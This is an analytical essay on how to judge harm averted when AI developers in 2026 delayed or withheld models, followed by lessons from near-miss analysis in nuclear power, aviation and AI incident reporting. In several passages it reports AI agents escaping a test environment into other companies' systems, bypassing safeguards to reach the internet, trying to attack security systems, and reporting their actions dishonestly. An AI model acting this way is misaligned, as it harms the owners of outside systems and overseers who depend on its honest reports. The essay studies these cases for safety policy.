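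If Anthropic is right, blocking this particular bypass averted almost no harm, because an attacker could have got the same help elsewhere. That doesn't prove the whole suspension was needless. Amazon had found the bypass within days of launch, and officials could reasonably have worried that somebody would soon find a worse one. By 30 June no tester had found a general way around the safeguards. This is some evidence against that worry, but the public had been able to try for only three days.

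Tom's Hardware also cites a report that officials acted partly because they suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says the officials never mentioned this suspicion when discussing the bypass. If it was one of their reasons, Anthropic's comparison with weaker models does not address it.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often. According to Anthropic, government testers considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Lutnick lifted the order after the company agreed to look for security risks, cooperate on protocols for future models and report malicious activity.

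The order may have caused some harm as well as prevented it. Partners using Mythos 5 to find and fix flaws lost access to it for two weeks, which gave attackers more time to find those flaws first. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

### What did the suspension cost Anthropic?

Anthropic had to tell investors about the suspension when it sold shares to the public that autumn, but the prospectus warnings that reporters quoted include no figure for lost sales. The company warned that similar orders could cause "significant reputational harm", according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Its warning of "material revenue losses" referred to events in February, when the president told federal agencies to stop using its models.

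FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) gives an outside estimate, comparing forecasts made before and after the order.

| Forecast | Before the order | During the suspension |
|---|---|---|
| Annualised revenue in May 2027 (central estimate) | $93 billion | $93 billion |
| Chance of a stock-market listing before 21 May 2027 | 88% | 78% |
| Company's value 90 days after listing (central estimate) | $1.05 trillion | $1.09 trillion |
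| Company's value 90 days after listing (low estimate) | $750 billion | $627 billion |

The revenue forecast stayed the same because most of the business ran on models that the order did not affect. The central estimate of the company's value rose because of SpaceX's successful listing, which was unrelated to the order. FutureSearch attributed the lower chance of a listing and the drop in the low estimate to the order. It raised the low estimate to about $720 billion once the models were available again.

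Anthropic priced its shares on 18 November, about four weeks earlier than the central forecast. By this analysis, most of the cost was a higher risk of a long delay. The long delay didn't happen, so that cost is almost as hard to find in the company's accounts as an attack that never took place.

Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). But Fable 5 came back on the first day of that quarter, so the slowdown is weak evidence that the suspension did damage.

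Other costs could fall outside the company. Fortune (2026) raised the possibility that foreign customers would turn to suppliers in their own countries and that OpenAI would hesitate to launch its next model. Some European lawmakers called the United States' power to cut off access a "kill switch".

### GPT-5.6

While Fable 5 was offline, OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners and delayed the full launch. Sobhan reports that OpenAI did this at the government's request. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, complained on 26 June that this "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal".

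An executive order of 2 June had created a voluntary scheme under which developers could give the government access to advanced models up to 30 days before release. OpenAI could in theory have refused the request. But the government had just taken a rival's best model off the market, and Kessler later told Congress that companies knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the scheme. It is therefore unclear who made the decision, or whose estimate of the harm it was based on.

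OpenAI later tested whether GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of the model, would try to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing a very difficult task. With its normal safeguards switched off, it tried to in 56% of the tests. This is evidence of a hazard from what the model does on its own, whereas the government's stated concern was foreign agencies misusing American models.

### Astra

In July, OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Soon afterwards, OpenAI found that Astra, a model it was still developing, might be a much better hacker than its predecessors. OpenAI responded to both problems with a series of overlapping pauses.

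| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed the breach |
| By 30 July | Altman said the breach had forced the company to pause model training |
| 7 August | OpenAI said it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, and paused internal work on it that fell short of stricter security rules |
| 18 August | OpenAI disclosed that it had paused some training for two weeks, and said its largest planned run was still on hold |
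| 28 August | OpenAI restarted a large training run |
| 1 September | OpenAI confirmed the critical rating and judged Astra's safeguards good enough for release |
| Later in September | OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra |

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports Altman's comments. OpenAI announced the two-week pause on 18 August, but OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) places it after the July breach. The pause applied to reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. The large run that OpenAI restarted on 28 August appears to be the one it had described on 18 August as its largest.

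The breach happened during a test inside the company, so pausing training addressed a danger that delaying the release would not have. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented it. If so, its researchers had been running models with weaker safeguards than those on its public products.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the new security work had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". It gives no total cost, but it does report that monitoring a model for dangerous behaviour takes about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. At that rate, OpenAI would spend about $20 million more for every $100 million of computing it monitors.

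The later tests confirmed the hazard. OpenAI rates a model "critical" if, roughly, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. Astra found such flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system, and OpenAI concluded that the model met that definition.

OpenAI also reported better safeguards. When testers tried to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of requests not refused fell from 41% to 8.5%, a factor of nearly five. But Astra is also more capable at hacking. If each successful request let an attacker do five times as much damage, the expected harm from these requests would be about the same as before. OpenAI has other layers of protection, so this is not an estimate of the total risk.

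The effect of the delay can't be measured from these results, because they compare Astra with an older model. To measure it, OpenAI would have to compare Astra as it was in early August with the version it released. Astra never tried to attack security systems in the tests where GPT-5.6 Sol had done so 56% of the time, but OpenAI attributes Astra's better behaviour to several long-running projects, so some of the improvement would have happened without a pause.

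*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI again delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model bypassed security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access. The summer's work had evidently not removed the hazard, although better monitoring may have helped the company notice the problem.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

The best evidence of a problem with a particular model concerns GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to launch in October. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations. One measured whether it stayed within its authorised tasks, and the other whether it reported its actions honestly.

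These faults would matter more in GPT-6.1 Astra than in most models. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, reports that OpenAI expected the model to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. People who supervise a model less rely more on its own account of what it did.

Still, a worse test result is evidence of a hazard and doesn't show how much harm a release would have caused. To estimate that harm, an analyst would need to know how often the model would overstep in real use, how often somebody would stop it in time, and how much damage it would do when nobody did. They would also have to subtract the harm done by GPT-6 Astra, which customers kept using instead.

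Suppose that GPT-6 Astra causes one damaging incident in every million tasks and that GPT-6.1 Astra would have caused two. Over 100 million tasks, cancelling the new model would prevent 100 incidents. The prevented harm would be $1 million if the average incident cost $10,000, or $1 billion if it cost $10 million. The same test results could be consistent with either figure.

The loss from the delay also depends on which models OpenAI already sold. It had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and added GPT-6 Sol and Luna the week before the news of the cancellation, so customers lost only the new model's advantage over the models already on sale. That advantage might have been large for companies that wanted to give an AI system long tasks without supervision.

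After releasing a GPT-4o update that flattered users, OpenAI promised to let problems such as deception block a launch. The cancellation was consistent with that promise. Unlike with that update, nobody will see how this model behaves in public use unless OpenAI releases it.

In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company should not be the one to make it. A company under more commercial pressure could have seen the same test results and launched anyway.

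### Anthropic's delay in training

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic was delaying pretraining by six weeks. Pretraining is the first main stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast amount of text. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes the relevant passage. Some reporters misunderstood what the company was delaying. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, described it as a delay to a model's release.

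The confusion is understandable because Amodei described other delays in the same essay. Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new models because its classifiers for detecting misuse were not good enough. It had also limited its staff's use of another model while it improved its monitoring. Those models already existed, but Anthropic had not begun to train the model affected by the six-week delay.

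Amodei wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief would need to copy. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff off work on more powerful models. Lotz adds that after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will try waiting 14 days before using it for research on improving later models.

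He measured the delay against Anthropic's lead. He wrote that the gap between American AI companies is usually a few months at most, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds 6 to 12 months. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival, or between an eighth and a quarter of the lead over China. Subtracting the delay from the lead makes more sense for delayed training than for a postponed launch, because a company that starts training later normally also gets its next model later. But Anthropic may have lost less than six weeks of progress if it used the same computers for other research in the meantime.

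Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had many times "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead", but he did not say how much.

Anthropic had no test result like the one for GPT-6.1 Astra because its model did not yet exist. It had to base its decision on its earlier models and the state of its security. But an early delay can reduce more kinds of harm than a later one. Better security protects the model from theft as soon as it exists, and better alignment makes it safer for the company's own staff to use. Delaying training also avoids widening the gap between the models the company uses and those the public can see.

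### Which costs and harms did anyone state?

| Case | Delay cost stated | Averted harm stated | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | No figure | No estimate | Outsiders gained access despite the restriction |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Possible reputational harm, no figure | No estimate | Weaker models matched the reported results |
| GPT-5.6 | No figure | No estimate | GPT-5.6 Sol often overstepped in tests without safeguards |
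| Astra | "Great cost", with monitoring at about 20% of the computing monitored | No estimate | Further tests confirmed the critical rating |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | No figure | No estimate | None from public use |
| Anthropic's next model | At least six weeks, which Amodei called very substantial | No estimate | None yet |

The public learned much less about the costs of delay than one might expect. Companies presumably have better figures internally, but they have commercial reasons to keep sales forecasts secret. Outsiders can at least count the days of delay and compare them with a company's lead. They did not get even a rough range for the harm averted, such as the number of serious attacks a company thought it might have prevented.

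The decisions about Fable 5 and GPT-6.1 Astra were based on very different evidence, but neither came with a number for a break-even calculation. When a hazard is announced without a harm estimate, readers may see any delay as justified because they imagine the worst outcome, or as needless because nothing happened.

### Are these announcements marketing?

Some people suspect that when a company calls its model too dangerous to release, the announcement is partly advertising, because it also tells customers and investors how powerful the model is. In the discussion under StanislavKrym's post, one commenter asked whether anyone could tell if Anthropic's delay was "safety-washing". The commenter suggested that the company might have just finished pretraining some models and planned to spend the next few weeks on later stages of training anyway.

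Others replied that Anthropic was making other sacrifices, such as moving researchers to safety work, and that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. These are reasons to doubt that the delay was entirely fake, but they are weaker evidence that it delayed training by a full six weeks, because even Anthropic's employees might disagree about when training would otherwise have begun.

Amodei expects caution to bring some commercial benefits. He wrote that many people join Anthropic because of its responsible practices, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Competitors then become more interested in the same practices. He thinks customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. A delay can therefore make a model safer and help the company recruit staff, in which case the lost time overstates the company's net loss.

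A company may also emphasise different things to different audiences. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic's prospectus for investors played down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to pay for safety. He also took it to mean that Anthropic would not slow down on its own. About a month later, in an essay calling for new laws, Amodei announced a delay by Anthropic alone and stressed its cost.

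Companies can also advertise that they don't need to pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that when OpenAI announced its slowdown in August, Anthropic said its own safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a slowdown. Anthropic announced a delay three months later.

The suspicion is more plausible in some cases than in others. Anthropic opposed the order against Fable 5, so it is unlikely to have staged that suspension for publicity. OpenAI had little to gain commercially from telling customers that its new model was more deceptive than the old one, although the admission may have improved its safety team's reputation. The suspicion is hardest to dismiss for Anthropic's training delay, because outsiders can't see the original schedule or what the company's computers did instead. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026)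 in September that temporary slowdowns were a good first step, but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

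## Can near misses stand in for accidents that did not happen?

None of the companies that held back a model in 2026 estimated how much harm it had averted. A safety team could instead count near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not because of luck or a remaining safeguard. Unlike averted harm, a near miss happens, so it can leave a record. Near misses are usually much more common than accidents.

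Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, divide the path to harm into four stages. A hazard is a flaw, such as a test environment connected to the internet by mistake. It becomes a situation when the flaw meets the outside world, such as when a company runs an AI agent in that environment. If the agent then tries to enter a stranger's server, the result is a near miss if a password stops it and a harm event if it gets in and does damage. Wei and Heim call both of these outcomes "incidents", but some laws and organisations use that word only for actual harm.

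A review that holds back a dangerous model usually stops this sequence at the hazard stage, so it prevents near misses as well as accidents. The near misses that still occur are mainly evidence of the danger that remains.

### Learning from rare accidents

An organisation that rarely has accidents has little experience to learn from. *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) describes how such organisations can study each rare event in more detail or treat events that almost happened as extra experience. For example, an airline that has never had a collision can still learn from the times its planes came close to one.

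The lesson of a near miss is often ambiguous. March and colleagues pointed out that when a pilot avoids a collision, the event is evidence both that the danger is real and that pilots can handle it. Which matters more depends on why the planes missed each other. If an alarm prompted one pilot to climb, a safeguard worked and will probably work again. If the planes merely happened to be at different heights, the next pair may collide.

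The nuclear industry failed to learn from a near miss in the 1970s. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water. The reactor was running at low power, and they closed off the leak after about 20 minutes. Engineers at the reactor's manufacturer wrote memos about the danger, but the warning never reached the operators of a similar reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. In March 1979, a valve stuck open there, the operators made the same mistake for more than two hours, and about half the core melted.

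### Accident pyramids

In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, estimated that for every accident that caused a major injury, 29 caused minor injuries and 300 caused none. Safety managers often draw these numbers as a pyramid. Many concluded that they could predict serious accidents by counting trivial ones.

The ratio varies widely, which makes averted harm hard to estimate. If the ratio were fixed, a factory that cut its harmless accidents from 3,000 to 1,500 could say it had prevented five major injuries. But Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm, or between four and five harmless incidents for each harmful one. They also cite an estimate that near misses are up to 300 times as common as harm. A hospital with 3,000 near misses would expect about 660 harmful events by the first ratio and 10 by the second.

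Part of the difference probably comes from what staff bother to report. The ratio also depends on the hazard, since a fall on the stairs is much less likely to kill someone than an explosion. Nobody can check how Heinrich classified his cases, because his original records are lost.

Managers can also wrongly assume that fewer minor accidents mean fewer major ones. Before an explosion killed 15 workers at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, the site had a low rate of ordinary injuries, which reassured its managers. But a worker's chance of cutting a hand has little to do with whether a tower will overflow with fuel. Reducing near misses can prevent accidents when both have the same cause, so an analyst has to look at the causes before drawing conclusions from the number of near misses.

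### How the US nuclear regulator scores near misses

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) models each near miss separately. It set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in the summer of 1979, shortly after the Three Mile Island accident. According to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), the programme's main aim is to estimate the combined risk from all American nuclear plants. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) describes a process with roughly five steps.

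1. Plants report certain faults and emergency shutdowns to the NRC. A contractor screens the reports, recently 100 to 200 a year, and rules out about 85% of them.
2. For each remaining report, an analyst works out what happened, which safeguards were unavailable, and for how long.
3. The analyst adjusts a computer model of that particular plant to match. Equipment that failed counts as failed, and everything else keeps its usual chance of failing.
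4. The model calculates the chance that further failures would have damaged the reactor's core. The analyst allows for repairs that the crew could have made in time.
5. A second analyst checks the result. The NRC calls an event a precursor if the chance was at least one in a million, and a significant precursor if it was at least one in a thousand. It reports significant precursors to Congress, and sends every precursor to the plant's owner for comment.

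In a hypothetical example, a storm cuts a nuclear plant off from the power grid while one of its two diesel generators is out for maintenance. The other generator starts, and the plant shuts down safely. The core would have been damaged only if all the remaining safeguards had failed.

| Remaining safeguard | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| Second diesel generator | 5% |
| Steam-driven cooling pump | 10% |
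| Crew restoring power in time | 20% |

If the failures are independent, the chance of core damage is

0.05 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.001.

This makes the storm a significant precursor, even though the second generator worked. With both generators available, the chance would have been 0.05² × 0.10 × 0.20, or 1 in 20,000.

This estimate depends heavily on the assumption that the generators fail independently. If there is also a 1% chance that something disables both at once, such as a bad batch of fuel, the chance of core damage with both generators available rises fivefold, to about 1 in 4,000.

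The programme also scores faults that nobody noticed at the time. Suppose the plant loses grid power about once every 50 years, and one generator was broken for 90 days but no storm came. The chance of losing power during those 90 days was about 0.5%. Multiplying that by the extra risk from having only one working generator (0.001 − 0.00005) gives about 4.7 in a million, so the broken generator still counts as a precursor.

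In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant found that leaking coolant had badly corroded the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The NRC put the chance of core damage from this and several other faults at 6 in 1,000, higher than the figure for the invented storm.

### What the scores add to a simple count

The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) covers 165 reports from 2024. Analysts examined 24 of them and found nine precursors, and an inspection revealed a tenth. From 2015 to 2024 there were 74 precursors, but two of them accounted for about 65% of the total risk, a difference that a manager who only counted events would have missed.

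An alarming event can also score low. In March 2024, a transformer at the Waterford nuclear plant in Louisiana caught fire, the reactor shut down automatically, and half of the safety equipment had to run on an emergency generator. The NRC estimated the chance of core damage at 6 in a million. For a reactor shutdown to count as a precursor, that chance must reach one in a million or the chance of core damage from a total loss of normal cooling at that plant, whichever is higher. Waterford's threshold was 18 in a million, so the fire did not count.

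The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* reports that, of 63,005 events and conditions evaluated for 1969 to 2005, 262 scored above one in a million.

| Chance of core damage | Number of events |
|---|---|
| Above 1 in 10 | 3 |
| 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 2 |
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 21 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 140 |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 71 |
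| 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | 25 |

The largest group is in the middle, so these numbers do not form a pyramid. Perhaps analysts were less likely to notice or fully examine the mildest events.

Adding up the lowest possible score in each row gives 0.36 expected core-damage accidents, and adding up the highest gives 3.6. American commercial reactors had one in those years, at Three Mile Island. The scores are about the right size, but this is a loose check because most of the total comes from the top three events.

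### Why the scores don't count averted accidents

Ten storms like the invented one would have a combined score of 0.01, which is the number of accidents one would expect from them with the remaining safeguards in place. The score measures the danger that the safeguards left, not the number of accidents the NRC averted, so a regulator should want it to be low.

To find out what a safeguard averted, an analyst has to repeat the calculation without it. Without the second generator, the chance of core damage in the storm would have been 0.10 × 0.20, or 2%, instead of 0.1%. The generator therefore averted an expected 0.019 accidents, 19 times the event's score. The same calculation for the cooling pump gives 0.009. But the analyst can't add the two results, because each was calculated with the other safeguard in place.

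The scores also depend on what the model includes. Most of the NRC's plant models leave out fires and floods that start inside the plant, so analysts have to judge those risks separately.

An AI company could follow the same steps after an agent misbehaved, but it would struggle to fill in the table of failure rates. The nuclear industry has decades of records on pumps and generators, while an AI company may have used a particular monitor for only a few months and may replace the monitored model before collecting much data. Its safeguards may also fail together. An agent that deceives one AI monitor could deceive a second in the same way, much as one batch of bad fuel can stop two generators. If the company multiplied the two monitors' failure rates as if they were independent, it could greatly underestimate how close a near miss came to causing harm.

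### When a near miss looks like a success

People often take a near miss as evidence that they are safe. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley of Georgetown University tested this in experiments published in *Management Science* in 2008. Students, NASA staff and space contractors read about a manager who was short of time and skipped an investigation of a possible design flaw in an unmanned spacecraft. The manager's decisions were the same in every version, but the endings differed. In one, the mission succeeded. In another, the flaw caused a problem, but the spacecraft survived because it happened to be at the right angle to the sun. In the third, the spacecraft was lost.

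Participants rated the manager about as highly after the near miss as after the trouble-free mission, and much lower after the loss, even though the manager had made the same mistake each time.

In a second experiment, participants decided whether to drive a Mars rover through bad weather that might wreck it. Everyone learned the odds of damage, but those who also learned that the rover had come through similar weather before were more willing to drive on. The earlier escapes made the risk feel smaller, although the stated odds were the same.

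People who do not know the odds can reasonably lower their estimate of the risk a little after a safe outcome. Dillon and Tinsley ruled out this explanation for the rover decisions by telling participants the odds. But the participants were making decisions about a hypothetical spacecraft.

The way a near miss is described also seems to affect how people respond to it. In a 2012 paper with Matthew Cronin, Dillon and Tinsley asked people about preparing for hurricanes. People took fewer precautions if their home had escaped damage in earlier storms, but this complacency faded if the description stressed how close they had come to disaster. A safety team that reports "the firewall blocked the agent" may therefore get a different response from one that reports "only the firewall stopped the agent".

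Claims Journal's *Airlines Learn From Accident Close Calls, Room for Improvement Still Needed* (2015) describes research involving Dillon and Tinsley showing that airlines missed useful safety information in some kinds of close call. In 2000, for example, a Southwest Airlines jet ran off the runway at Burbank, California, smashed through a metal fence and stopped near a petrol station after its pilots made a steep, fast approach known as a "slam dunk". The researchers called this a case of "normalization of deviance", in which people come to see a risky practice as ordinary because it has not yet caused obvious trouble.

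Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, argue that each satisfactory answer makes users rely on an AI system a little more, whether or not it deserves their trust, and that serious failures may be too rare to correct this habit. A programmer who has accepted 500 changes from an AI agent without trouble may stop reading them. The paper does not measure how common this is.

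### The Washington collision

On the evening of 29 January 2025, a passenger jet about to land at Reagan National Airport in Washington collided with an Army helicopter over the Potomac River. All 67 people on the two aircraft died.

Investigators from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) then examined earlier flight records and counted 944,179 commercial take-offs and landings at the airport between October 2021 and December 2024. In that time, an airliner and a helicopter came within one nautical mile of each other horizontally and 400 feet vertically on 15,214 occasions, or about 390 times a month. On 85 of those occasions, about twice a month, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet vertically.

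The helicopter route passed under the approach to one runway, and at one point a helicopter at its maximum permitted height could be only about 75 feet below a landing jet. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, had access to this information but did not move the route. In January 2026 the NTSB found that the crash was caused partly by the FAA's failure to regularly review its helicopter routes and the available data.

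All 15,214 close approaches had ended safely, but this was weaker evidence that the arrangement worked than it may have seemed. When something has never happened in n attempts, a rough 95% upper limit on its chance of happening in each attempt is 3/n, which here is about 1 in 5,000. At 390 close approaches a month, the record was consistent with a rate as high as one collision every 13 months or so.

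Reading the 15,214 figure as a count of near-collisions also exaggerates the danger. Many of those aircraft were most of a mile apart, and their pilots could see each other. In an NRC-style analysis, analysts would ask what still kept the aircraft apart in each case. On the night of the crash, the controller was relying on the helicopter's crew to see the jet in the dark and keep clear of it. The jet's collision-avoidance system does not issue instructions to climb or descend so close to the ground. Anyone who had asked this question about the 85 closest cases would have had strong grounds to act.

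Pilots can also report near collisions, but reporting is voluntary, so the official table *Number of Pilot-Reported Near Midair Collisions (NMAC) by Degree of Hazard* warns that its totals may not be representative. In Washington, automatic records had captured the close approaches whether or not a pilot reported them. Better reporting alone would not have prevented the crash, because someone also had to analyse the data and be able to change the route.

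### What counts as an AI incident?

AI has no equivalent of the NRC programme. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) found no widely adopted system for tracking near misses. Definitions of a near miss also differ, so the same event may count under one and not under another.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, separates actual from potential harm. Its paper *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) describes an incident as an event in which AI leads to harm, such as injury, damage to property or a violation of human rights. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm, including a near miss. Hazards can arise at any stage of an AI system's life, so a dangerous fault that reviewers find before release can count as one.

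The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, counts a near miss as an incident. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) gives the example of Uber's self-driving cars running red lights. The database records faults that have not yet led to an incident as "issues", a category its editors plan to align with the OECD's "hazards".

California's SB 53 is much narrower. It requires developers of the most advanced models to report four kinds of "critical safety incident", normally within 15 days. Three of them require harm:

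- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk leads to actual harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.

The fourth type of "critical safety incident" in California's SB 53 covers some near misses. A developer must report when a model deceives the developer to get around its controls or monitoring, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk. But the requirement does not apply to deception in a test designed to provoke it, so the law leaves out many of the findings a safety review is meant to produce. New York's RAISE Act now uses the same definition.

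The EU AI Act requires reports of serious incidents, which it also defines mainly by actual harm. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has a separate commitment on serious incidents for the most powerful models. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) explains that companies send reports under this commitment to the EU's AI Office rather than to national regulators. The code also covers serious security breaches, such as the theft of a model's weights, which can come to light before anyone is hurt, but it does not require companies to report near misses in general. Findings from before a model's release belong in a separate safety report.

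| Framework | Does it cover near misses? | Does it cover findings before release? |
|---|---|---|
| OECD | Yes, as hazards | Yes, as hazards |
| AI Incident Database | Yes, as incidents | Yes, as issues, if they become public |
| SB 53 | Only some cases of deception | Not deception in tests designed to provoke it |
| EU code of practice | Only some, such as certain security breaches | In a separate safety report |

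Companies may not report events that fall just outside a legal definition. Wei and Heim describe research on American state laws that required companies to report data breaches but exempted encrypted data. Companies did not report breaches in which thieves had taken the encrypted data and its decryption key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about breaches fell by 13.1%.

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a definition of "incident" that does not depend on harm. Before releasing an advanced model, a company would have to write down why it believes the model does not threaten national security. An incident would be any event that weakens one of those claims. Suppose a company claims that its model can't help an amateur break into a well-defended computer. If an amateur used it to do so in a harmless demonstration,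 the company would have to tell the government within 24 hours.

This definition would cover the near misses that matter most to a reviewer, because they show that the reasons for releasing the model were wrong. But a company could reduce its incidents by claiming less, so someone else would need to check that the claims were strong enough. Ortega's proposal also covers only models released to the public.

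### Were the 2026 agent cases harm or near misses?

In the July breach, OpenAI's agents entered other companies' systems. Anthropic later disclosed that its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests they had been told were simulations. Pustozerova and colleagues describe such cases as agents exceeding their intended limits and gaining unauthorised access.

These break-ins are probably best classed as harm, because even if an intruder takes nothing, the owner has to find out what happened and secure the system again. But the known damage was small compared with what a capable hacking agent could do, so they were also near misses for something much worse. A report that labels them only as harm would include the clean-up but leave out that larger danger.

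Other cases from 2026 fall earlier in the sequence. The internal OpenAI model that bypassed safeguards and reached the internet in September was a near miss if it did no damage outside the company. GPT-6.1 Astra's poor safety-test results were evidence of a hazard, because OpenAI cancelled the launch before customers could use the model.

California's law might not have required companies to report any of these incidents. Nobody has reported deaths or injuries from the break-ins. Anthropic's September assessment found no attempt at concealment in the four cases it covered, so the deception clause would not apply to those cases either. The public learned about some of the year's most informative AI near misses largely because companies chose to disclose them.

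### Why more reports can mean less danger

The number of reported near misses depends on how many occur and what share of them people notice and report. Suppose a company's agents have 1,000 near misses in one year, and its monitors catch 10% of them. The next year the company improves both the agents and the monitors, so there are 600 near misses and the monitors catch half. If every near miss caught is reported, reports rise from 100 to 300 even though fewer near misses occurred.

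| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Near misses that occurred | 1,000 | 600 |
| Share detected | 10% | 50% |
| Near misses reported | 100 | 300 |

Reports triple although near misses fall by 40%. An outsider who saw only the bottom row would think the agents had become more dangerous. Conversely, a company that cuts its monitoring can appear to become safer.

Public AI databases have this problem in an extreme form. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, analysed 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database and warned that sampling bias heavily affects its statistics, because the cases come mainly from news reports. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, found that four named people had submitted about half of the 657 incidents the database held in May 2024. One of them had submitted 149, so the yearly total could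 change noticeably if that person stopped submitting for a while.

Companies' own monitors also miss many incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. That figure leaves out incidents that nobody noticed.

People report more when they don't expect punishment. American pilots and other aviation workers can report safety problems to a system that NASA runs. NASA removes their names, and the FAA generally can't use the reports to penalise them. The system has received more than two million reports since the 1970s. Wei and Heim write that American railways tried to copy it, but only 23 of about 800 companies took part. They doubt that AI companies would be much more willing to take part, because AI companies compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details.

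A company that rewards its safety team for a falling number of near misses gives people a reason to stop looking for them. It would do better to track near misses per million agent tasks, sort them by which safeguards remained, and keep one detection method unchanged for comparison. If it publishes the total, it should also publish the share of tasks it monitored.

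## How have other fields estimated harm that never occurred?

Estimating averted harm requires working out what would have happened without the safeguard, and near misses can't substitute for that estimate. Atmospheric scientists, epidemiologists, pharmacists, auditors and intelligence officials have all made such estimates. Some have held up well, and others shrank greatly when outsiders checked them.

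### The ozone layer

In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, would destroy the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet (UV) light. High in the atmosphere, sunlight breaks CFCs apart and releases chlorine atoms, which react in two steps:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The second step frees the chlorine atom to start again, so one atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules. Governments agreed to limit CFCs in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 and later tightened the limits until production largely stopped.

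To estimate what regulating ozone-depleting gases prevented, Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009), in *What would have happened to the ozone layer*, simulated a "world avoided" in which nobody regulated these gases and production grew by 3% a year. In that simulation, 17% of the world's ozone is gone by 2020 and 67% by 2065, compared with 1980. By 2060, the UV that causes sunburn has more than doubled in northern mid-latitude summers.

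This counterfactual is unusually strong because scientists had measured the reactions in laboratories and observed their effects in the atmosphere. The researchers could change one input, the amount of CFCs, and calculate the rest from the same chemistry that explains the real ozone hole. They also chose a cautious growth rate, below the 3.7% to 4% a year at which the gases had been increasing before the controls.

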